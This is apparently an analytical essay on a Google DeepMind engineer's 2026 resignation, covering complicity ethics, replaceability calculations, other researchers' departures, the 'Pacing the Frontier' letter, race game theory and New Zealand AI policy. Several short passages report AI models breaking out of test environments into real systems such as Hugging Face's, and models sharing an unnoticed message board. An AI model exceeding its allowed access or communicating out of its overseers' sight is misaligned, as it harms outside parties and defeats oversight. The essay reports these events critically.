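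If only the results matter, George should take the job, because his family would have an income and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning gives no special weight to the fact that George himself would be working on the weapons. He held that people are specially responsible for what they do, as opposed to what others do, and that requiring George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever that would produce better results is an attack on his integrity.

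Staying is harder to defend for a chip engineer like O'Callahan than for George. George does good in the laboratory only by being less productive than the man who would replace him. An engineer who stayed for that reason would have to do poor work on purpose while taking a generous salary to do it well.

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist in much the same position as George. He distinguished the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter from the excuse that somebody else would make it anyway. He answered the first with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit does anyone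 perceptible harm, but all the lunches are gone again. Glover concluded that a share in a large harm counts even when nobody could detect that share by itself.

Glover's argument bears on O'Callahan's first reason for staying. As one engineer among many, several steps away from the models, he has a small and hard-to-trace share of any harm. On Glover's argument, that share is still not zero, particularly if the chip would affect hundreds of millions of people.

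The excuse that somebody else would do it is harder to answer, and Glover took it more seriously. If a replacement would do exactly the same work, refusing has no direct effect, so Glover looked at side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others. A resignation nobody hears about has few side effects, but O'Callahan sent his to the whole team and then published it.

### Answering to God

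O'Callahan thought that having to answer to God for speeding up AI made the "someone else will" argument "rather less forceful for us believers". The argument is that the future would be nearly the same whether he or a successor did the work. In Christian teaching, God also judges each person for what they have done, so a successor would be responsible for their own work, and O'Callahan could not use it to excuse his.

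The passage from Esther fits this surprisingly well, though O'Callahan did not explain the connection. Mordecai is sure that help will come from elsewhere if Esther keeps silent, so she is replaceable, but he would still hold her responsible for her silence.

O'Callahan only called the argument "less forceful", so it still has some weight. He expected God to consider how far people push the future in a better direction, which partly depends on what would have happened without them. An all-knowing God would also know which colleagues O'Callahan might have persuaded by staying. So answering to God removes an excuse for doing harmful work but doesn't settle whether to resign.

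A version of the argument works without God. Hardly anyone would forgive a hired killer because another was available for the job. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz applies similar reasoning to large groups, such as the thousands of airmen who took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945. The city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind, but Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference their own part made.

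This secular version has to assume that the project is wrong. The killer clearly wrongs his victim, but building a chip that also helps patients and students may not be wrong. An engineer who believes the chip will do more good than harm has nothing to excuse, and one who is unsure has to go back to the evidence on jobs, access and risk. Most of the people O'Callahan met were in a weaker position, because they already doubted that AGI would be good for humanity. Their justification for working on it depended almost entirely on the claims that somebody else would build it and that DeepMind would build it better.

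The religious and secular versions also share a weakness. Someone who cares mainly about not taking part in wrongdoing may leave a post where he could have prevented great harm. Williams's view makes a person's own actions matter more than other people's, but it would be strange if that always outweighed the results. If another year at DeepMind would have given O'Callahan a good chance of averting a catastrophe, he ought to have stayed, and it is hard to believe that God would blame him for staying.

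### A worked example with invented numbers

The effect of a resignation depends on how quickly the company fills the post and how good the successor is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chip needs three more years of work, and that one engineer's work over those years would bring it to market 30 days earlier than if the post stayed empty. The engineer resigns, and the company takes six months to find a successor, who is 80 per cent as productive.

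Leaving the job vacant for six months delays the chip by 30 × 6/36 = 5 days. Over the other 30 months, the successor saves 20 days where the original engineer would have saved 25, which adds another 5 days. The resignation therefore delays the chip by 10 days, a third of the 30 days the engineer would have saved by staying. If the company had an equally good successor ready within a month, the delay would be less than one day.

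The engineer could also stay and try to persuade the company to postpone the chip by a year. To match the 10-day delay from leaving, this would need a 10/365 chance of success, or a little under 3 per cent. If a public resignation had a 1 per cent chance of causing the same postponement, the expected delay from leaving would rise to nearly 14 days, and persuasion would need an almost 4 per cent chance of success to match it. Few software engineers could honestly claim that much influence over a company of Google's size, though a chief scientist might.

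The calculation covers only one company. If Google hires the successor from another AI chip company, that company has a vacancy and may fill it from a third. The chain ends when a company leaves a post unfilled or hires someone who would otherwise have worked on something else, such as web browsers. The industry may therefore lose more from a resignation than Google does. The industry loses nothing if the engineer joins a rival. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several top Google researchers, including a co-leader of the Gemini project, had joined rivals by August. Google lost their expertise to its competitors.

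A safety researcher's resignation can make things worse, because if nobody as careful fills the post, the company may miss a danger that the researcher would have found. But a processor is no safer when its designer is worried about AI, so the case for staying to do the work better was much weaker for O'Callahan than for someone who tests models for deception. To make AI safer by staying, he would have had to rely on influencing people outside his own job.

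### What influence from inside can do

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried harder than most to change the company before leaving it. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes a campaign that began in early 2026 over Google's sale of cloud services to the US Department of Homeland Security. It grew into an attempt to stop Google from providing its AI to the Pentagon without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

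Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways of overseeing the work. Specialists in military and surveillance law praised the proposal, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Junior employees gave it a first review, but Turner never heard from the senior staff. Google signed the deal a few weeks later, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he judged that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers resigned, because its AI teams depend on a few stars who are hard to replace. He thought ten of those stars, or perhaps fewer, might be enough to put pressure on the company. So he had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had already spoken out against using AI for autonomous weapons, and hoped Dean would threaten to leave. Turner guesses that Dean never did. Dean did sign a legal brief supporting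 Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the US government over Pentagon terms it had refused.

Replaceability also matters to the employer, because a threat to resign puts pressure on a company only if it would struggle to carry on without that employee. O'Callahan was not running Gemini, and by Turner's reasoning Google could manage without him.

Turner considers the Pentagon contract perhaps the clearest red line that Gemini will ever face. Since employees with ethical concerns couldn't win a single binding provision there, he questions whether they ever could. He also thinks that people who pledge not to support such weapons and then stay make their next pledge less credible, because the company learns that they won't act on their pledges.

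The first point rests on one case, which was unusually hard because the US government was pressing for the terms and had already punished Anthropic for refusing them. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Employees might have more success influencing a safety test or a release date, where their company has more freedom to choose. The point about pledges is stronger but applies to fewer people. O'Callahan had signed two public letters about the pace of AI, and neither committed him to resign if companies ignored it.

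"Pacing the Frontier", the second of those letters, is better evidence for staying. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists signatories who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company. A letter from current employees shows concern inside the labs in a way that one from former employees could not. But the endorsement by itself required little of Anthropic, and the company cited its own research as a reason for it, so the employees may have been asking for something Anthropic already supported.

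When critics leave, the colleagues who remain are on average less worried. O'Callahan had heard in November that this was already happening at DeepMind. His own departure left his team with one fewer person likely to ask colleagues whether its chip was a good idea.

On the other hand, people who leave can speak more freely because they no longer depend on the company for a salary or promotion, although they may still owe it confidentiality. O'Callahan gained less from this than most, since he had already named his employer and predicted disaster on the same page of his blog. But when he resigned, he explained in public what his team was trying to achieve.

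### Others who left in 2026

Many of the year's other departures fall into two groups, one concerned with loss of control over AI and the other with its military use. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, belongs to the first. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Huamani (2026) reports Coxon's view that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Jamaica Observer's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who left DeepMind in July, warned in September that AI could become uncontrollable. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports that Josh Engels came from DeepMind's AGI safety team.

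Turner left over the Pentagon contract, as did Sofia Liguori, another research engineer at DeepMind. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori joined in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity through power grids. She began to doubt the company when she learned of Project Nimbus, its contract to supply Israel with cloud and AI services. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal in April, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. TechRadar's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* reports that René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google, also resigned over the Pentagon's use of Google's models for classified work.

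| Person | Work | Main reason for leaving | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, DeepMind | Pentagon contract | Left 9 June |
| Bilal Chughtai | Research engineer, DeepMind | AI may become uncontrollable | Left in July |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher, Anthropic | Race to superintelligence | Announced 8 September |
| Josh Engels | AGI safety team, DeepMind | Severe harm within five years | Spoke out in September |
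| Robert O'Callahan | Software engineer on a chip team, DeepMind | AI is advancing too fast for people | Resigned 25 September |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, DeepMind | US and Israeli military contracts | Resigned in October |

O'Callahan is the only person in the table who worked on hardware. He liked the company but objected to the purpose of his own team, whereas Liguori's project was harmless, even useful, and she left because of what other parts of the company were doing. It is easier to show that people are responsible for their own work than for their employer's other contracts, so his case for resigning relies less on a broad idea of complicity than hers does.

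Liguori and O'Callahan have more similar opinions of AI than their reasons for leaving suggest. Liguori told colleagues that AI might help to protect ecosystems in a better world, but that racing to deploy AI agents in "*this* society and historical moment" was a terrible idea. O'Callahan also limited his objection to the present. Biddle contrasts Liguori with the researchers who fear that AI will turn against humanity. O'Callahan shares that fear but resigned mainly over a more immediate concern, so he doesn't fit clearly on either side of the contrast.

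Jacopo Pantaleoni's resignation from the chipmaker Nvidia is an earlier parallel. He joined in 2001 and rose to principal engineer, then resigned during the company's AI boom and gave up a substantial amount of stock. Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia Engineer’s Message to Google AI Researchers* that Pantaleoni urged researchers at Google to leave their company too.

Turner was unemployed when he published his account. When someone leaves for a competitor that pays more, outsiders have little reason to think they resigned out of conscience. Where people go after resigning also affects the pace of AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a company that presented itself as more careful, but it became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors in the race that Coxon was protesting against.

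### What the departures changed

Coxon's resignation had the clearest effect on public debate. Huamani reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders backed his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Reach figures measure how many people may have seen the posts, not how many read them carefully or changed their minds. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so Coxon may have affected the timing of his announcement more than its content. The audience was also ready for bad news, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The same warning might have gone almost unnoticed a year earlier.

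Still, the attention probably helped later critics such as O'Callahan, whom 凤凰网 presented as the latest in a series that included Coxon and Chughtai. A series is more convincing to the public than one resignation, because any individual might be eccentric or have a private grievance. But it is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests, because these critics may have encouraged one another, and people who were content to stay made no announcement.

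There is much less evidence that the 2026 departures changed what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests that summer, but the break-outs prompted the pauses, which came before Coxon resigned. Turner's departure in June did not end the Pentagon contract, which Liguori was still protesting in October. There is no sign that O'Callahan's resignation changed Google's plans for the chip.

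Earlier cases show that employees can sometimes change their company's policies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, but it removed that prohibition in February 2025. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them and released former employees from their promises.

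When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all its staff, and the board could grant their one demand at once. This was the most effective threat to resign from a frontier lab, but it had nothing to do with slowing AI down. O'Callahan, by contrast, acted alone and objected to the speed of an entire industry.

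Kokotajlo's success is perhaps the better guide for someone in O'Callahan's position. He too was one employee, but he objected to a contract clause that embarrassed his company and was easy to drop. Cheaper AI is central to Google's business, so getting Google to give up a chip would take far more pressure.

Turner concluded that society can't rely on ethical employees to stand firm, and that it needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. O'Callahan had also called for strong regulation well before he resigned. When he left, he gave up the chance to weaken Google's resistance from inside, but he can now argue for regulation in New Zealand without working for a company it would restrain.

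## Whether AI development can be slowed

O'Callahan's colleagues told him that if they didn't build AGI, someone else would. He thought that only governments could change that. In November 2025, he wrote that good outcomes from AI require "beating the prisoners' dilemmas with strong national and international AI regulation", and admitted that this was daunting. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) used the same term. By then, many people at the frontier labs had come to think that a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

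### Two labs in a race

Suppose two equally advanced labs each choose between racing and pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 6, in invented units that combine profit and safety. A lab that races gains 5 from new business, some of it taken from its rival, which loses 2. Racing also adds danger, which lowers each lab's payoff by 3. The table lists lab A's payoff first.

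| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Lab A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (8 instead of 6) or races (3 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by pacing. This can happen even if both labs care about danger, because each takes full account of the danger to itself but ignores the harm it does to the other lab and to everyone else.

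A promise to pace doesn't help, because each lab still does better by breaking it. Rules with penalties can. Suppose inspectors catch a racing lab with probability q and fine it F. Racing is worth 2 more than pacing whatever the rival does, so a lab will pace if

q × F > 2

With an even chance of detection and a fine of 6, a racing lab expects to lose 3:

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
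| Lab A paces | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Lab A races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now both labs pace, and neither pays a fine. But if inspectors caught only one racing lab in ten, the fine would have to exceed 20, more than twice the best payoff in the table. A company can't pay more than it has, so rules that nobody can verify are unlikely to work, however harsh the penalties.

### Where the model fails to fit

Many labs are competing to build advanced AI. If one of two equal labs stopped, half the danger would go away, but if one of ten stopped, at most a tenth would, and perhaps none if the danger comes from whichever lab builds superintelligence first.

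Some labs also value safety more than the labs in the table do. A lab that subtracted 6 instead of 3 for the danger it adds would be worse off racing, so it would pace even if its rival didn't. But a lab that cares a great deal about safety may race anyway, because it believes a careful leader is safer than a careless one. If several labs each believe they would be the careful leader, their concern for safety speeds up the race.

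The payoffs change again if one racing lab is enough to cause all the danger. Suppose that danger lowers each lab's payoff by 6. If its rival paces, a lab now gets 6 by pacing and 5 by racing, so it prefers to pace. If its rival races, it gets −2 by pacing and 3 by racing, so it races too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Both labs would pace if each trusted the other to do the same, so learning how worried their rivals are would help a great deal, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it wouldn't change either lab's choice.

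The leading lab can use some of its lead to work on safety and still be ahead, but delay is expensive even for that lab. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, explained that a new model earns high margins for only a few months before competitors catch up, and every week of delay shortens that period.

Finally, the labs face the same choice with each new model, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose each lab paces until the other cheats and then races for good. A lab that cheats gets 8 once and 3 in every later round, instead of 6 every time. If d is the weight a lab gives to each round compared with the one before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

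6 / (1 − d) ≥ 8 + 3d / (1 − d)

which is true when d is at least 0.4. But a lab that expects its next model to give it an unbeatable lead has no later rounds to worry about. Cooperation of this kind would therefore be most likely to break down just before superintelligence.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that O'Callahan signed (thezvi reproduces the full text). The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow too quickly for people to understand or control. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

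The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. Besides Amodei, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. By one estimate quoted by thezvi, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent in Google's AI workforce. On these figures,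 O'Callahan was in a smaller minority at his company than he would have been at Anthropic.

The list gives O'Callahan's job as senior staff software engineer. Jacob Coxon, Bilal Chughtai, Josh Engels and Sofia Liguori also signed, so at least five of the people who left frontier labs in 2026 had supported the letter. O'Callahan added no comment to his signature, but two days later he wrote on his blog that he had signed "for a very simple reason: I agree with the statement" (O'Callahan, 2026).

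He probably wanted more than the letter requested. In 2023 he had signed a call for an actual six-month pause, and by September 2026 he thought AI was already moving much too fast. The letter is about automated research, so it is relevant mainly to his argument about future risk. Governments could limit the training of stronger models while companies kept making existing ones cheaper, which he objected to in his own team's work.

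Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the letter was too timid. The letter opens with the hope that AI could help create a much better future. Soares replied that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the commutes it might allow. thezvi also wanted stronger language but defended the letter's vagueness because it let people sign without agreeing on the size of the risk.

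The signatures may have been more useful than the request, because they showed that other people wanted to slow down. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, commented that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs all know that the others want to slow down. That is true if the race is a stag hunt. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the labs would slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards were in place. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. But if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, slowdowns that depend on goodwill will not last.

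### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block training runs it judged too risky. A lab that built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

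The evaluators would make cheating easier to detect. The power to block a training run may deter a rich company better than a fine, because it would take away the gain from racing. The waiting period covers the internal use of new models, which Hassabis's proposed standards body would largely not cover. Internal use matters more now that AI does so much of the research, as METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic suggests. If a lab takes six months to build each generation of models, a 90-day wait would stretch that to nine, and the lab would build four generations in three years instead of six. The effect would be smaller in practice, since researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

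None of this would have stopped O'Callahan's team, because Amodei's plan regulates the development of powerful models and not the price of running them.

### Regulatory capture and sincere warnings

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors.

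There are some grounds for suspicion, since a company with billions in revenue can afford compulsory testing more easily than a newcomer can. According to Willison, Amodei also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation shortly before the employees' letter came out. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A crackdown might make it harder for hostile governments to catch up, but it would also protect Anthropic's business.

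The waiting period, however, would most hurt the company with the strongest model. If that company is four months ahead of a rival that doesn't have to wait, a 75-day delay uses up more than half its lead. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for such a delay.

Other critics think the warnings are a form of marketing. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) argues that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

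O'Callahan thought the warnings were sincere. 凤凰网 reports that he had seen no solid evidence of people exaggerating the risk for commercial gain, and he was in a fairly good position to notice if his colleagues had. When he toured DeepMind's offices, none of them raised the dangers before he did, and people running a scare campaign would surely have mentioned them more often.

But O'Callahan knew Google best, and Sacks was criticising a plan by the head of Anthropic. An engineer would also be unlikely to see how executives plan their lobbying or talk to investors.

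Regulatory capture also doesn't require anyone to be insincere. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had the support of both Baptists, who sincerely disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. In the same way, a thousand honest engineers could help pass a law that suits their employers. O'Callahan's testimony therefore answers O'Connell and Philip Ball better than it answers Sacks. Answering Sacks would require examining the bill itself, including which companies it exempts and who appoints the evaluators.

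Events in 2026 also count against the marketing theory. A reputation for dangerous products may impress investors, but it can also keep those products off the market. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models because of what it could do.

### China and verification

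The US can't use its laws to fine Chinese labs. If only American labs had to slow down, they would be in the worst position in the first table, with a payoff of 1 while their rival got 8. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, commented on the letter that American labs might coordinate quite easily, but that an arms race with China could drive both countries to take terrible risks. According to Axios, Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are closing the gap with American ones. A later agreement couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

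This is a strong argument against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but not against a short one. With a six-month lead, American labs could wait 90 days once and still be ahead, though a second wait would use up the rest of the lead. An agreement also wouldn't have to include every country at first. Dean Ball thinks the United States and China would be enough to start, and Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, noted that China had indicated it wanted to work together on safety.

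The argument also assumes that winning is valuable. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the first country to build one does not get the payoff of 8. The game would then be closer to a stag hunt, and both governments could have a selfish reason to hold back, provided each believed that the other also saw the danger.

They would still need to check on each other. Nolan reports that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and limits on both sides. Inspectors can count missiles, and they could probably find the largest data centres from their size and power consumption. But the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run agents that do AI research, and it is much harder to tell from outside which they are doing. Labs can also improve their algorithms without building new data centres. More efficient chips would make checking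 harder still, because a lab could do the same training in a smaller data centre, so if O'Callahan's team succeeded, it might make a future agreement harder to enforce.

Even the labs don't always know what their own systems are doing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had also spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in. A foreign inspector with limited access would presumably miss even more. Evaluators working inside the labs, as Amodei proposes, would have a better chance of noticing such problems, but China and the United States would both be reluctant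 to admit each other's evaluators.

Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, suggested the treaty that protected the ozone layer as a model. Countries that joined it restricted trade with those that didn't, which was an effective penalty, and limits on the sale of advanced chips could serve the same purpose for AI. But labs would have much more reason to cheat than chemical companies did, because the companies could switch to substitutes for the gases they had to give up, while labs have no substitute for a more capable model. Modest agreements, such as a short wait before each major advance, are probably the most likely to last because there is less to gain by breaking them.

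### What New Zealand can do

O'Callahan published "What New Zealand should do about AI" on 7 October 2026, a month before the general election in New Zealand, his own country. The post is about what the country can do, although people also ask him what they can do as individuals or in their churches.

He had called for strong regulation a year earlier, but his government's policy was far from that. *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the country's business ministry, MBIE, is subtitled "Investing with confidence" and aims to speed up private companies' use of AI. The law firm DLA Piper's *Quick on the uptake* (2025) quotes the government's "unwavering support for private sector investment in AI", which it called an economic necessity. Companies can claim a 15 per cent tax credit on eligible research and development, including work on AI.

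The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* describes the government's approach to regulation as "light-touch". The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, urged business people to use Anthropic's Claude and disrupt themselves before world events did. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, planned to cut another 8,700 public service jobs and hoped AI would help make up for the lost staff.

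Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI at Victoria University of Wellington, has been a persistent critic. In the university's *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* (2025), he objected that the strategy essentially left out risks such as the use of AI to mislead voters. It also omitted the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. He feared that systems designed and trained for other populations could treat Māori unfairly in health care or the courts. The Spinoff's *Flight of the Conchords and AI* reports that more than 800 members of the public signed an open letter for regulation that Lensen wrote with two other experts. These criticisms mostly concern harm from AI already in use, so they are closer to O'Callahan's resignation email than to his writing about superintelligence.

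In July 2026, New Zealand still had no law specifically on AI (Massey and Ferrier, *AI Regulation*, 2026) and no dedicated AI regulator (IAPP, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, 2026). Lensen told The Spinoff that this made the country look out of touch to its trading partners. At that stage, only the Greens had published an AI policy, a one-year moratorium on new consents for data centres. The election on 7 November has probably not changed the law yet, since Parliament stops sitting before an election and parties often take weeks to form a government afterwards.

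In April 2026, Lensen, Plaut and colleagues suggested an international AI initiative in *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*, published by interest.co.nz. The original Christchurch Call followed the 2019 attack on two mosques in the city, which the gunman broadcast live on Facebook. New Zealand and France persuaded other governments and large technology companies, including Google, to make voluntary commitments against terrorist content online. The AI proposals include standards for auditing bias and reporting environmental impact.

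The first Call shows that a small country can bring powerful companies together after a shock. But removing videos of a massacre was a small sacrifice for those companies and protected their reputations, whereas a lab that slows down may lose its lead. A new Call could plausibly get companies to audit their models for bias, but it could not by itself get them out of a prisoner's dilemma, because it would have no penalties.

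New Zealand has little bargaining power of its own. The ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, published a warning that a country of New Zealand's size will have to accept AI on whatever terms the companies offer. The University of Auckland's *Why having an AI hub is no guarantee of wealth* (2026) describes the country as a customer and a host, but not an owner or producer.

Hosting data centres could still give New Zealand some influence. *NZ's AI data centre boom* (2026) reports that the Singapore-based company Datagrid is planning a 78,000-square-metre "AI factory" near Invercargill, and that Amazon has announced data centres in Auckland as part of a NZ$7.5 billion investment. The government could require their operators to report large training runs and admit inspectors. If New Zealand did this alone, developers could train their models in another country, as they could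 under the Greens' moratorium. But as part of an international agreement, the requirement would leave one less place to hide a training run. New Zealand could also test the reporting rules before larger countries adopted them.

The government has much more control over how quickly AI changes life at home, and the speed of that change was O'Callahan's main complaint in his email. It can decide how schools use AI, what help people get when they lose their jobs, and what evidence hospitals need before relying on an AI system. It could also wait to see whether AI can do the work of 8,700 public servants before cutting their jobs.
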